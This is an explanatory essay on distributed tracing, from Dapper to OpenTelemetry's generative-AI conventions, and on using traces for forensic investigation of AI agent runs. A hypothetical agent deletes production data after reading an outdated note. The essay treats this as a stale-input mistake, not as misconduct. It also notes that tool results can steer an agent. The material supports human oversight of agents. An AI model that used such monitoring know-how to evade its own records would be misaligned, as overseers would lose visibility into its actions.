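# Distributed tracing and blameless postmortems as a basis for investigating AI agents

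## How a distributed trace works, and how an agent differs from a request

Distributed tracing records what happens to one request as it passes through many programs on many computers. Each program records the work it did for the request and when, and a shared identifier lets engineers put the records together. A blameless postmortem is a written account of an outage or other incident that looks for causes in the system rather than blaming a person or team. Engineers use both to keep large websites running, and now also to find out what an AI agent did and why. In an agent, a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Both practices developed around web services, which are much more predictable than agents.

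### Why a web search needed tracing

Dapper, which Google built to trace requests through its own services, set the pattern for later tracing tools. In *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) use a web search to explain why it was needed. A front-end server receives the query and passes it to many hundreds of query servers, each searching its own piece of the index. The query may also go to systems that choose advertisements, check spelling, or look for images, videos and news. A single search can involve thousands of machines, and a delay in any one system can hold up the results page.

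An engineer who sees only the total time knows that something is wrong but little else. Teams add and change services from week to week, so the engineer may not know which ones the search used. A different team builds each service, so nobody is an expert on all of them. Another client's traffic may also have slowed the search, because the machines serve many clients at once. Sigelman and colleagues report that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a large service was slow.

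Ordinary logs are not much help here, because each server keeps its own and mixes all its requests together. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of Wikipedia, which in June 2006 ran on 33 web caches, 4 load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. Suppose a user edits a page, reloads it and gets the old version because a cache is returning a stale copy. An administrator has no common way to work out which logs to open or how to match lines between them. Trying to reproduce the problem may not work either, since the administrator's own request will probably take a different path.

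Google wanted tracing that covered everything and was always on, because unusual behavior is often hard to reproduce. Tracing therefore had to add so little overhead that no team would be tempted to switch it off, and it had to work without any effort from application programmers. Sigelman and colleagues thought that a system relying on every programmer's cooperation would break constantly.

### One request through five servers

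A trace is the set of all spans that share one trace identifier, and it normally records the work done for one request. Each span records one timed operation. It has a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually a parent span, which records the operation that triggered it.

The Dapper paper has an example small enough to draw. A user's request reaches a front end, A. To answer it, A makes remote calls to two other servers, B and C (a remote call runs a function on another machine and brings back the result). B can answer right away. C first needs work from two further servers, D and E. Once C has heard from both it answers A, and A answers the user. With made-up identifiers and times, the trace looks like this:

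```
trace 7f3a

span 1   parent: none   A handles the request    0–90 ms
├── span 2   parent: 1      A calls B            4–13 ms
└── span 3   parent: 1      A calls C            5–85 ms
    ├── span 4   parent: 3      C calls D       17–29 ms
    └── span 5   parent: 3      C calls E       17–71 ms
```

Span 1 is the root because it has no parent. To rebuild the tree, software gathers every span with the trace identifier 7f3a and places each one under its parent. No server needs information about the whole tree, so E's records end up in the right place even though E has no information about A. Dapper's real identifiers are 64-bit integers, long enough that two traces will almost never share one.

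An engineer can now see where the 90 milliseconds went. The call to C took 80 of them, and C spent most of that time waiting for E. Making B faster wouldn't reduce the total, because A would still be waiting for C. The chain of calls that determines the total time is called the critical path. One Google engineer wrote a small library to extract it from the traces of slow searches, and found that most of them had run into poor network performance somewhere along that path.

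Some researchers built the tree without identifiers. They left the programs unchanged, recorded only the messages between machines, and used statistics to infer which messages belonged together. This method works on any system, but it needs more data to be accurate, and the result is still an inference. Sigelman and colleagues chose explicit identifiers, even though this meant somebody had to alter the programs.

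### How the identifiers travel

The calls from A to C and from C to E must each carry a trace context, a small set of identifiers that lets the receiver's spans join the same trace. Instrumentation is the code that creates spans and passes on the context. Google put nearly all of it into a few libraries that its programs already used, and the core was fewer than 1,000 lines in C++ and fewer than 800 in Java.

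The user's request has no context when it arrives at A, so the library starts a root span with a new trace identifier. A thread (one sequence of instructions running inside a program) handles the request, and Dapper attaches the context to storage that belongs to that thread alone, where any code the thread runs can find it. When that code calls C, Google's remote-call library looks up the context, opens span 3 with span 1 as its parent, and sends the trace and span identifiers to C with the call. There, the same library attaches them to the thread that handles the call. C's own calls to D and E then get span 3 as their parent, and the team that wrote C doesn't have to do anything about tracing.

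Threads alone can't carry the context, because programs often defer work. C might send its call to D and leave behind a callback, a piece of code that runs when D's answer arrives. The original thread then moves on to another request, and a different thread may well run the callback. Most developers at Google built their callbacks with one common library, so Dapper's designers changed that library to store the creator's context in each callback and attach it to whichever thread runs the callback.

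Uber's first widely used tracing system, Merckx, lacked this step and kept its data in thread storage. That failed once the company adopted Tornado, a Python framework that handles many requests at the same time in a single thread, because one storage slot could not hold separate data for each request (Uber, 2017). Merckx also could not pass context between services, so it could record that one service had called another but could not follow the request any further.

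Clocks are a separate nuisance. The span for a remote call contains times from both the caller and the server, and two machines' clocks never quite agree. Suppose A's clock has the call to C leaving at 5 ms and the answer arriving at 85 ms, while C's clock has the call arriving at 135 ms and the answer leaving at 195 ms. On the face of it, C received the call after A already had the answer. What rescues the record is that a call must leave before it arrives, and so must an answer. Sigelman and colleagues use this ordering to put a lower and an upper bound on the server's times. If C's clock is ahead of A's by *θ* milliseconds, then

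135 − *θ* ≥ 5 and 195 − *θ* ≤ 85,

so *θ* lies somewhere between 110 and 130. The remaining uncertainty of 20 ms is the time the two messages spent on the network, which is A's 80 ms less the 60 ms that C measured. (The tree above takes *θ* to be 120.) On a fast network the bound is tight enough for most purposes.

Each program writes its spans to a file on its own disk, and a background process moves them to a central database, usually within seconds. Sending the spans back with the answers would have been simpler in some ways, but a large trace can hold thousands of spans, while the answer it belongs to is often under ten kilobytes. Some servers also answer their caller before all of their own calls have finished, so spans from the remaining calls would be too late to include in the answer.

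Dapper records each call's timing, status and function name, but not its content, meaning the text or data that the program sent or received. It omits content because it may include information that an engineer investigating a slow service shouldn't see. Developers can add their own notes, and 90% of traces had at least one. Dapper also uses sampling, which means it keeps only a fraction of traces.

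### What Dapper found and what it missed

By 2010 about 200 Google engineers were using Dapper's interface on a typical weekday. The team behind the service that checks new advertisements against Google's policies used it from the first prototype and estimated that it had cut the service's delays by two orders of magnitude. That estimate covers a full rebuild of the service, so the improvement can hardly all be due to Dapper. The same team also used traces in a way that is closer to an investigation. When a program at Google crashed or threw an error during a traced request, the error report included the trace and span identifiers, so an engineer could go straight from the error to everything else that had happened in that request.

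Sigelman and colleagues report that Dapper could not follow requests through programs that managed their work in non-standard ways. The developers of 40 C++ applications and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, had to pass the context by hand. A few more programs communicated through libraries without instrumentation and left no spans. The Dapper team could only estimate how many processes supported tracing, because a process that produces no spans does not show up in Dapper. An empty place in a trace can therefore mean either that nothing happened there or that nobody recorded it.

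The tree can also misattribute work. A server can often work more efficiently by writing several requests to disk at once. Dapper allows a span only one trace identifier, so one request appears responsible for the entire write and the others appear to have had no part in it. Fonseca and colleagues found the same limit in X-Trace, which could not naturally represent several requests merging into one.

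Even in the setting it was built for, Dapper was better at finding the slow part of a system than at explaining why it was slow, so engineers mostly used a trace to decide where to look next. A request may be slow only because it waited in a queue behind other requests, which belong to other traces. Sigelman and colleagues write that Dapper proved more useful for performance problems and general understanding than for finding faults.

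### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

Similar systems preceded Dapper. *Pinpoint* (Chen, Fratkin and colleagues, 2002) tagged real client requests as they moved through a Java application, then used data mining to find the components associated with failures. In tests with injected faults, it identified the faulty components with high accuracy. *Magpie* (Barham, Isaacs and colleagues, 2003) was meant to work without changes to the application's source code. It logged low-level events on a web server and a database server, and linked each request's events by matching network messages sent with messages received. The prototype still had to add a unique identifier to each request to follow it from one group of threads to another.

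X-Trace (2007) had the data model closest to Dapper's. Each operation carried a task identifier, its own identifier and its parent's. X-Trace was also designed to follow requests from one organization into the next. Each organization would keep its own records, and the shared task identifier would let the organizations cooperate if they chose to.

The Dapper paper came out after the X-Trace paper, but Sigelman (2016) dates Dapper's deployment at Google to 2005, two years before the X-Trace paper. The Dapper paper claims only "over two years" in production by April 2010, so the 2005 version was presumably an early one. The paper describes its main contribution as reporting on a system that had already been running for years at very large scale.

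Other companies then copied Dapper. Engineers at Twitter built a basic version during an internal Hack Week, and the company released it as open source in 2012 under the name Zipkin, according to Twitter's *Distributed Systems Tracing with Zipkin*. Uber began building its own system, Jaeger, in 2015. Google and Twitter each had one dominant library for remote calls, which made instrumentation fairly easy. Uber's services used four programming languages and an assortment of libraries, so its engineers had to write instrumentation for each language themselves. The number of services also grew from about 500 in the fall of 2015 to more than 2,000 by early 2017. The engineers gave up Zipkin's data format, partly because it allowed spans to form only trees and they wanted more general graphs. Uber's team made the central part of Jaeger open source in the spring of 2017, according to the Linux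 Foundation's *Announcing Jaeger 1.0 Release!* (2017).

By then it was clear that instrumentation took the most work in tracing. Sigelman called this the field's "dirty secret". Somebody who writes a database library wants its calls to show up in traces but cannot know which tracing system each user has. Sigelman and others started OpenTracing in late 2015 to address this problem. It gave library developers one standard set of functions to call, with any tracing system behind it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software, later accepted the project (CNCF, *OpenTracing Joins Cloud Native Computing Foundation*, 2016).

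In January 2018 Google released OpenCensus, which Google's *OpenCensus* (2018) describes as the open version of the library the company used internally. Part of the reason, according to Google's *The value of OpenCensus* (2018), was that the teams behind its cloud databases wanted to match a customer's trace of a slow call with Google's own trace of the same call, and that maintaining instrumentation in seven languages was costing too much.

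There were now two standards, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Sigelman and McLean (2019) write in *A Brief History of OpenTelemetry So Far* that the biggest problem with either project was the existence of the other. In May 2019 the two merged into OpenTelemetry, an open standard and accompanying software for producing traces, metrics (measurements over time) and logs. The leaders planned to stop work on the old projects before the end of that year, but formal retirement took longer. CNCF (2022) announced the archiving of OpenTracing in January 2022, and OpenTelemetry's timeline dates the archiving of OpenCensus to July 2023.

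On May 21, 2026, CNCF moved OpenTelemetry to "graduated", its highest level of maturity. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies, and more than 1.3 billion downloads of the Python package in twelve months. Many of the databases, web servers and libraries that an agent uses can therefore already produce spans in a common format, but those spans may not contain what an investigator needs. OpenTelemetry's maintainers list agents among the new workloads that still need attention, and the trade outlet TFiR writes that tracing standards for ordinary services "do not automatically extend" to agents.

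### Site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineers are the people who most often read traces during an outage. The name comes from Google, where in 2003 a newly hired software engineer took charge of a "Production Team" of seven and ran it as a software engineer would. *Introduction*, the opening chapter that engineer wrote for Google's book on the discipline, defines site reliability engineering as what happens when a software engineer designs an operations team. These engineers keep a service available and fast, and Google caps their routine operational work at half their time so that they can spend the rest writing software that removes the need for it. They also write a postmortem after every significant incident, recording what happened in detail, looking for all of its root causes and assigning work to prevent a repeat. Google calls this culture blame-free, with the aim of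 exposing faults and fixing them rather than avoiding or minimizing them. Postmortems depend on good records, and the same chapter describes logs as records kept for "diagnostic or forensic purposes" that nobody reads until an event gives them a reason to.

### What an agent does

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops or someone stops it. Suppose an engineer instructs an agent to find out why last night's backup failed. Software around the model sends it the instruction and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out an action, in this case listing the log files. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The model then requests to open one of the logs, which shows a message about a full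 disk, and next requests to delete some old files. Each time the software calls the model, the model works from its context window, the text it is given for that call, which usually includes the earlier steps.

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A transcript is the ordered record of the run's instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. Agent forensics means reconstructing what the agent did, what it had been given and what caused its actions.

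An agent's run resembles a request in that it has steps, the steps take time, and some of them call other machines. The main difference is who decides the steps. For a request, a programmer wrote the code that makes A call B and C, so an engineer who wonders why A called C can read that code. But no programmer specified that the backup agent should ask to delete files at its third step. The model produced that step from its input text, and it might produce a different one tomorrow from the same instruction. The input text includes the results of tool calls, so one sentence in a log file can change everything the agent does afterwards.

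Failures also look different. When E is slow, the trace contains a long span that is easy to spot, but an agent can delete the wrong folder even though every command ran quickly and reported success.

### What Dapper could take for granted

Dapper's designers could rely on several properties of the programs they traced. Sigelman and colleagues discuss most of them, but never state that a traced program has no interest in what its record contains, presumably because nobody had reason to doubt this about software such as a spelling checker.

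| Assumption | What it meant for Dapper |
|---|---|
| Work has a start and an end | A user's request opens the root span and the answer closes it. |
| Calls nest | Every span except the root has one parent, so a trace is a tree. |
| Shared libraries see everything | Nearly all work passes through the few libraries that Google instrumented. |
| Notable patterns recur | What happens once in a busy service will happen thousands of times, so a sample is enough. |
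| Content can be left out | Names, times and identifiers are enough to find the slow part. |
| The traced program has no interest in its record | A server does the same work whatever its spans will show. |

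## Dividing an agent run into traces and spans

When an agent's software calls a model, ordinary instrumentation produces a span because the call is a web request. The span includes the call's duration and status code, but not the model's name, the amount of text the model received, or whether the model answered the user or requested a tool. Developers who wanted useful traces of language-model applications first had to decide what counts as one operation and what to record about it.

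### Separate schemas, then a shared one

Before any standard existed, the AI monitoring company Arize created OpenInference, and Traceloop created OpenLLMetry. Both produce ordinary OpenTelemetry spans with added attributes, which are named values such as the name of a model. OpenInference also assigns each span a kind, such as model call, tool, agent or retriever (a search for relevant documents). OpenLLMetry has a different list of kinds, which includes workflows and tasks. Any tracing system can store spans from either, but a search written for one schema will miss spans from the other.

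OpenTelemetry then extended its semantic conventions to generative AI. In December 2024, its *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* had documents for model calls, events and metrics, but none for agents. Those were added later, and the conventions kept changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the attribute for a model's provider and revised how spans record the chat history. Version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools, and version 1.41 added workflows.

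### What each operation records

Five of the operations in the conventions matter most for agents.

| Operation | What its span records |
|---|---|
| `chat` | One call to a model, which returns text or requests a tool call |
| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool |
| `invoke_agent` | One invocation of an agent, either on a remote service or inside the caller's own program |
| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service |
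| `invoke_workflow` | One execution of a larger process, which can include several agents |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation's name and the provider's name for a `chat` span. The provider's name can be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and a library may record OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model. Two other attributes help identify the model by recording which one the software requested and which one responded. A request for `gpt-4` might be answered by `gpt-4-0613`, and if the provider switches versions between two runs, only the responding model's attribute will change.

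The span can also contain the reason the model stopped. A model that reached its length limit may have broken off in the middle of a plan, which matters when interpreting the plan. Counts of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) can help identify missing context. An agent's input usually grows with every step, so a sudden fall in input tokens suggests that the software shortened the context window and that the model no longer had some of the earlier text. Recording prompts, outputs and the definitions of available tools is opt-in.

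An `execute_tool` span can include the tool's name and an identifier for the tool call. The model's output contains the same identifier, so if that output was recorded, an investigator can match a request to its execution even when the model requested several tools at once.

How much detail a trace contains beneath an `invoke_agent` span depends on where the agent runs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives OpenAI's Assistants API and AWS Bedrock Agents as examples of remote services, and LangChain and CrewAI agents as examples of agents that run in the caller's process. An in-process agent's model and tool calls can appear directly under its `invoke_agent` span. For a remote agent, the caller's own instrumentation may produce only one nine-minute span, with no record of the steps within it, because the loop ran on another company's servers. A later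 version of the conventions defines a separate span for each case.

A `create_agent` span records the agent's configuration, including its name, description, version and requested model. An agent may be created months before it is invoked, so this span will often be in a different trace from the incident. The agent identifier and version on the `invoke_agent` span link it to the `create_agent` span, if the application supplied them.

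### Whether the names are stable

OpenTelemetry assigns a status to everything in its conventions. In its April 2026 tables for generative AI, every attribute whose name begins with `gen_ai` has the status "Development", the lowest level, and so do the operations. The only stable attributes listed are the error type and the server's address and port, which come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions and are not specific to AI. Secondary sources disagree about the status of the generative AI conventions, and the monitoring company OpenObserve writes that stability varies by area.

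The project has since moved the work to a dedicated repository, and the old location now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directing readers there. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository's creation to May 5, 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and found on August 21 that the repository still had the status Development and no official release. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described a test in which a team of agents writes new instrumentation against the conventions and engineers review it. So people are building on the conventions, but the names can still change.

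An investigator may encounter both old and new names. OpenTelemetry tells the maintainers of instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier not to change its default output, so users get the newer names only if they set an option. One program in a company may therefore record the provider as `gen_ai.system` while another records it as `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for either name returns only part of the evidence, with no warning that the rest is missing.

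Model providers have adopted the conventions anyway. On October 14, 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta in which customers can send traces from its hosted agents, programming interface and software libraries to any OpenTelemetry tool. These standard traces include every agent turn, model call and tool use, along with delays, token counts and identifiers. Honeycomb, which sells tracing software, notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sets many of the standard attributes but uses its own span names, which begin with `claude_code`. Honeycomb publishes a configuration that translates them.

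### A three-hour run as a tree

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to clean up a test database by deleting leftover rows. The agent works for three hours and makes 40 model calls and 60 tool calls. There are more tool calls because the model can request several in one response. In model call 5, the model requests a file of setup notes. One of the notes is outdated and identifies the production database, which holds real customers' data, as the test database. Model call 6 is the first to have this note in its context window. No harm occurs for another two hours, until the model requests the deletion of rows in the production database in model call 31 and the software carries it out.

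With one span for the agent, one for each model call and one for each tool call, the trace has 1 + 40 + 60 = 101 spans:

```
trace 9c20

span 1   parent: none   invoke_agent             0:00:00–3:00:00
├── span 2    parent: 1   chat                     model call 1
├── span 3    parent: 1   execute_tool list_files  tool call 1
│   ...       spans 4–11: model calls 2–4, tool calls 2–6
├── span 12   parent: 1   chat                     model call 5
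├── span 13   parent: 1   execute_tool read_file   tool call 7: the notes
├── span 14   parent: 1   chat                     model call 6: reads them
│   ...       spans 15–77: model calls 7–30, tool calls 8–46
├── span 78   parent: 1   chat                     model call 31: orders deletion
│                                                  2:19:56–2:20:09
├── span 79   parent: 1   execute_tool run_sql     tool call 47: deletes rows
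│                                                  2:20:09–2:20:10
│   ...       spans 80–100: model calls 32–39, tool calls 48–60
└── span 101  parent: 1   chat                     model call 40: final report
```

The call numbers and the remarks after the colons are for the reader. The spans don't contain the remarks, and by default span 79 doesn't contain the name of the database either. The count leaves out the spans that the database's own library would add below the tool calls if it were instrumented.

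In the five-server example, following the branches of the tree led to the slow server. Here, 100 spans have the same parent because the same loop started them, so the tree is accurate but explains little. The deletion looks like any other step because it took one second and reported success. A sentence in the model's input connects span 14 to span 78, and recording that connection takes something other than a parent identifier, such as a span link.

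Agents that delegate work produce deeper trees. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to its agent platform, includes a recorded example in which a main agent starts two subagents (agents that each handle part of the task). In 97 seconds, the three agents produced 24 spans, made up of 11 for model responses, 10 for tool calls and one for each agent. Each subagent's steps appear under it in the tree, so an investigator can tell which agent ran a command. The subagents worked at the same time, for 24 and 21 seconds, but only the timeline shows this overlap because the tree doesn't give the order of events.

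Dividing a single tool call can also help. In Claude Code's traces, Anthropic places two spans under each tool call, one for the wait for a person's permission and one for the execution. Without that division, a command that waited an hour for permission looks like a command that took an hour to run. In the database example, the two spans would also help show whether a person approved the deletion, which is likely to be one of the first questions anyone asks.

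### Where one trace stops and the next begins

Dapper's users rarely had to choose a boundary for a trace, because a user's request already supplied one. Sigelman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that offline jobs, which process large amounts of data with no user waiting, could also benefit from tracing, but that the trace identifier would have to belong to some other meaningful unit of work. They suggested a range of keys in the input data, or one shard of the job (a portion that one machine handles). An agent run that spends three hours cleaning a database is more like such a job than like a web search, but nobody divides the agent's work into shards beforehand.

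The smallest possible unit is the model call, which is also the easiest to record because every call goes through one library or one gateway. A gateway is a program that passes requests from an application to a model provider. Grepture's *OpenTelemetry Export* describes the drawback in the company's own gateway, which used to export each call as a separate web request, so an eight-step run appeared as eight disconnected entries. Recorded this way, the database run would become 40 traces of one span each, and the 60 tool calls might leave no spans. Arize warns developers who write their own loop around Anthropic's library that automatic instrumentation captures the model calls, but the loop and the tools don't appear until the developer adds spans for them. Less is lost if somebody recorded the content of the calls, because the input of a late model call usually repeats most of what came before.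 Without content, little is left beyond a list of calls and how long they took.

Several products instead use one trace per user turn, which covers the work from a user's message to the agent's response. OpenAI does this, and in Claude Code one span covers each turn. A practical advantage, which the documentation doesn't state, is that software can detect the end of a turn because the model stops requesting tools and returns an answer. It is much harder for software to tell whether the engineer's task is finished, since the engineer may reply that the other test database needs cleaning too.

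In the database example the engineer gives one instruction, so the turn and the run are the same. But suppose the agent had stopped after an hour to ask how old a row must be before it counts as leftover, and the engineer had answered. The outdated note would then be in the first trace and the deletion in the second. Somebody who opened only the second trace would see the model pick the production database for no apparent reason. Information can also arrive outside any turn. For example, an Anthropic add-in sends customers one tree of spans per turn but gives each uploaded file its own span outside that tree. If the engineer had uploaded the notes, the most important evidence would have been outside the turn's tree.

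One trace per run fits this incident best because it keeps the note and the deletion together. It still omits whatever happened before the run began, such as who wrote the note and when it went out of date. Somebody also has to decide when the run is over, and the trace is incomplete until then.

The session is the largest of the four units. It holds a series of turns, possibly about several tasks. In OpenAI's recorded example, the turn has the status "Completed" while the session is "Idle", since the user can come back tomorrow and continue. A single trace for a session would therefore have no natural end. It would also mix unrelated work, so a question about yesterday's weather report might be in the same tree as the deletion. For these reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic give each turn its own trace or span instead of treating a session as one trace, and a shared session identifier makes it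 possible to collect them afterwards. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* likewise tells customers to get a list of sessions first and then request the traces.

A session's record also differs from the model's input. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) treats the session as separate from the context window. The session could still contain the outdated note at model call 31 even if the software had already removed it from the model's input. Finding the note in the session would show that the agent once read it, but not that the model still had it when it ordered the deletion.

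Of these arrangements, a trace for each turn or run with a session identifier seems the most useful, because an investigator can then look at either a single trace or the whole session, provided the identifier is present. OpenTelemetry calls this identifier `gen_ai.conversation.id` and asks instrumentation to fill it in when it is readily available, for instance when a framework manages the conversation's history or the provider stores it. Developers who manage the history themselves may add the identifier but don't have to, so custom-built agents are the most likely to lack it. The data company Redpanda requires the identifier on every span, including those below the root, and its product omits spans without it from transcripts.

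### Spans that have not ended

All four choices run into the same difficulty, because OpenTelemetry's standard software sends a span only after it has ended. Until then, the library holds the span in the program's memory and adds attributes as the operation runs. This is sensible for a web request, because the duration and final status aren't known until the request ends, and sending each span once keeps the traffic down. A request that takes 90 milliseconds is also unlikely to be interrupted by a server crash, and if it is, thousands of similar requests will have left complete traces.

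The database agent's root span is open for three hours, and there is only one such run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code collects finished spans and exports them every five seconds by default. Suppose an export leaves at 2:20:08 and the operating system kills the agent's process at 2:20:12, two seconds after the deletion. By then the tracing system has received spans 2 to 77. Spans 78 and 79 have ended but are still in memory, so they are lost with the process. Span 1, the root span, has not ended, so no exporter receives it.

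The 76 remaining spans all refer to a missing parent, and no record of the deletion survives. This gap matters because investigators often most need the last seconds before a crash. A normal exit is safer because Claude Code tries to send any unsent spans, but it gives up after a short time if the receiving system is slow. Claude Code can also lose spans without a crash, because by default it keeps working and discards them without reporting an error if the receiving system is unreachable.

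When an agent works for days, its root span may be missing all that time even though nothing has gone wrong. Its finished steps arrive one by one and refer to a parent that the tracing system has not yet received. Software that waits for a trace to end before deciding whether to keep it may have to wait for days. OpenAI's platform builds traces only after a turn ends, so there is no trace at all before then. Even after that, traces can be incomplete for a while. Token counts, for example, may arrive late, and OpenAI warns that a blank count means "unknown", not zero.

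Developers have several partial ways around this. The simplest is again the conversation identifier. If each of the 76 surviving spans carries it, an investigator can still collect them and order them by time without a root. This recovers the structure but not the missing steps. It also fails if the software sets the identifier too late. core0-io's *Traces*, the documentation for an agent-monitoring program, describes a root span that receives its conversation identifier only when the turn closes. OpenTelemetry's short list of attributes that instrumentation should set as soon as it creates a span includes the operation and the requested model, but not the conversation identifier.

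A second method is to send an event when a step starts instead of waiting for the span to end. An event records a single moment, so it is complete as soon as the software creates it. Claude Code produces one event for the decision to allow or deny a tool call and another for the result. If there is a decision to allow `run_sql` but no result after it, the command probably started, and an investigator can check the database's own log next. OpenAI provides live events for a session, and Anthropic lets developers fetch a session's raw events by its identifier.

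Start events help only if they are delivered, however. Claude Code exports its logs every five seconds too, so an event from 2:20:09 would have been lost along with the spans. Developers can shorten the interval, or they could make the software wait before each tool call until another machine has stored the start event. Dapper's designers could not have added such waits to a web search, but they would add little to an agent's run time. If each wait took 50 milliseconds, 60 tool calls would add three seconds to a three-hour run.

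Partial spans are the third method. The software sends an incomplete copy of the span when the operation starts and a full copy with the same identifier when it ends, and the tracing system replaces the first with the second. The root of the database run would then be visible within seconds of the start. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, works in roughly this way, creating a record at the start of each step and updating it at the end. The tracing system has to support such replacement, or it may store the same operation twice. A partial span with no ending is ambiguous, since the agent may have crashed or may still be working. To tell these cases apart, the software has to keep sending updates while the operation runs, so that a long gap suggests a crash.

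Some programs close abandoned spans themselves. A change proposed on GitHub for the agent program OpenClaw creates a root span when a message joins the queue and ends it once the agent has processed the message. If the second event never comes, a timer removes the orphaned root after five minutes. This keeps old spans from piling up in memory, but it can mislead an investigator. When a timer closes a span, the end time is when the timer ran out, and the work may have stopped well before that or may still be going on. An investigator can only tell that a timer set the end time if the span also records what closed it.

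## Recording what caused each step

A parent-child edge in a trace records that one operation called another. In the database run, the model read an outdated note and two hours later ordered a deletion from the production database. The trace of that run has 100 parent-child edges. Each runs from the agent's loop to a step the loop started, and none connects the note to the deletion.

Some writing on AI tracing overlooks this. In *Traccia*, a paper about their company's tracing product, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) write that a trace tree makes the source of a hallucination or policy violation easy to find. That is plausible when the source is a faulty call, but every call in the database run worked.

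### Calls and information

In an ordinary service, information mostly travels through calls and their responses. In Dapper's example, server A calls server C with the data C needs, and C returns its result. If that result is wrong, the error probably came from C's own code, from what A sent, or from what D and E returned to C, all at most one edge away from C in the tree. Caches and databases are exceptions because they hold data from earlier requests, but with the tree and the source code, an engineer usually has only a few places to check.

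An agent's model calls share information through the context window, where earlier text stays unless something removes it. Model call 2 can depend on call 1, call 3 can depend on calls 1 and 2, and call 40 can depend on 39 earlier calls. The number of pairs in which an earlier model call could have influenced a later one is therefore

1 + 2 + … + 39 = (40 × 39) / 2 = 780.

The tree has no edge for any of these pairs, because all 40 model calls are children of span 1. By model call 31, the input can contain the outputs of 30 model calls and the results of 46 tool calls. The outdated note is one of those 76 items. The only path from span 14, where the note first enters the input, to the deletion order in span 78 goes up to span 1 and down again, as it does for any two steps in the run.

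An agent's mistake can cause a failure many steps later. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that agents working on software issues often take more than 40 steps, and that a flawed early step can lead to errors that appear only at the end. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, call this delay "temporal displacement". In their example, an outdated memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. They also point out that OpenTelemetry's spans don't capture where a piece of reasoning came from or how fresh a memory was.

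### When one parent is too few

The problem is older than agents. Leavitt (2014), in *End-to-End Tracing Models*, separates three relations that people tend to draw with the same arrow:

- Activation means that one operation directly started another.
- Dependency means that an operation cannot happen, in any execution, until another one has.
- Happens-before, which comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, means only that one event could have influenced a later one.

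A span's parent records activation. An operation may have been started by one other operation and still depend on several.

Leavitt found a real case of a step with two causes in the Hadoop Distributed Filesystem, which spreads files over many machines. During a read, blocks of data move along a chain of machines, and a machine can receive another block only once its acknowledgment has arrived and another block is ready to send. A tree of spans can record only one of these conditions as the parent, so it leaves out the other. X-Trace kept both because it records individual events and allows any number of edges into each one.

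Spans are limited to one parent because tracing libraries usually keep open spans in a stack. A new span's parent is the span on top, and when the new span ends, its parent becomes the current span again. If a span had two parents, the library would have no rule for which one to return to. Leavitt proves that events can represent anything spans can, since a program can write one event when a span starts and another when it ends, but that spans can't represent everything events can. Spans are still easier to understand because they look like the familiar stack of function calls. OpenTelemetry also gave up some expressiveness to be easier to understand, according to DOCC Lab's *Bridges as a First-Class Citizen for Distributed Tracing*, a project page from Tufts University.

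Dapper has a similar restriction. Each span can belong to only one trace, so Dapper attributes a merged disk write to a single request. An engineer who opens that request's trace will look for a fault in a request that did nothing unusual. Sigelman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they were considering ways to log just enough extra information to tell such cases apart.

Agents merge work too. When a context window fills up, the software may ask a model to summarize the earlier steps and continue from the summary. The summary's span has one parent, the loop, so if a summary of 50 steps contains a mistake, the tree doesn't show which step it came from. The same happens when a program combines notes from several agents' runs into one memory record.

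### Submitters and triggers

Even complete records can leave two defensible answers about which request a piece of work belongs to. In *Principled Workflow-Centric Tracing of Distributed Systems*, Sambasivan, Shafer and colleagues (2016) drew this lesson from tracing systems they had built, including Stardust, which traced requests to a storage system. In an example from their talk, a write request takes about 20 ms, and Stardust's trace is blank for nearly all of that time.

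A disk write filled the gap. The system had to move an older block of data from its cache to disk, which took 20 ms. An earlier request had put that block in the cache. That request is the submitter of the disk write, and the request that had to wait for it is the trigger. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend assigning the work to the submitter when managing resources, because it created the data, and to the trigger when diagnosing a slow request, because it had to wait. They had expected to run their diagnosis tool, Spectroscope, on the existing version of Stardust, but they needed a revised one.

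The same question applies to an agent's memory and shared files. Suppose a different agent wrote the setup notes a month before the incident, when the address in them belonged to the test database. That agent's run is the submitter of the note, and the cleanup run is the trigger of the damage.

A trace that follows the trigger covers the day of the deletion, from the engineer's instruction through the reading of the notes to the deletion itself. A trace that follows the submitter starts a month earlier and continues into every run that has read the notes since. It helps an investigator find out how the bad address got into the notes and which other agents have read it, including any that haven't deleted anything yet. An investigator needs both traces, and will probably start from the trigger because that is where the damage is.

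Recording this history matters more for an agent than it did for Stardust, because a note can change what the agent does next, while the old block delayed the later request without changing what that request did. A trace that leaves out the note's history may leave out the main reason for the agent's action.

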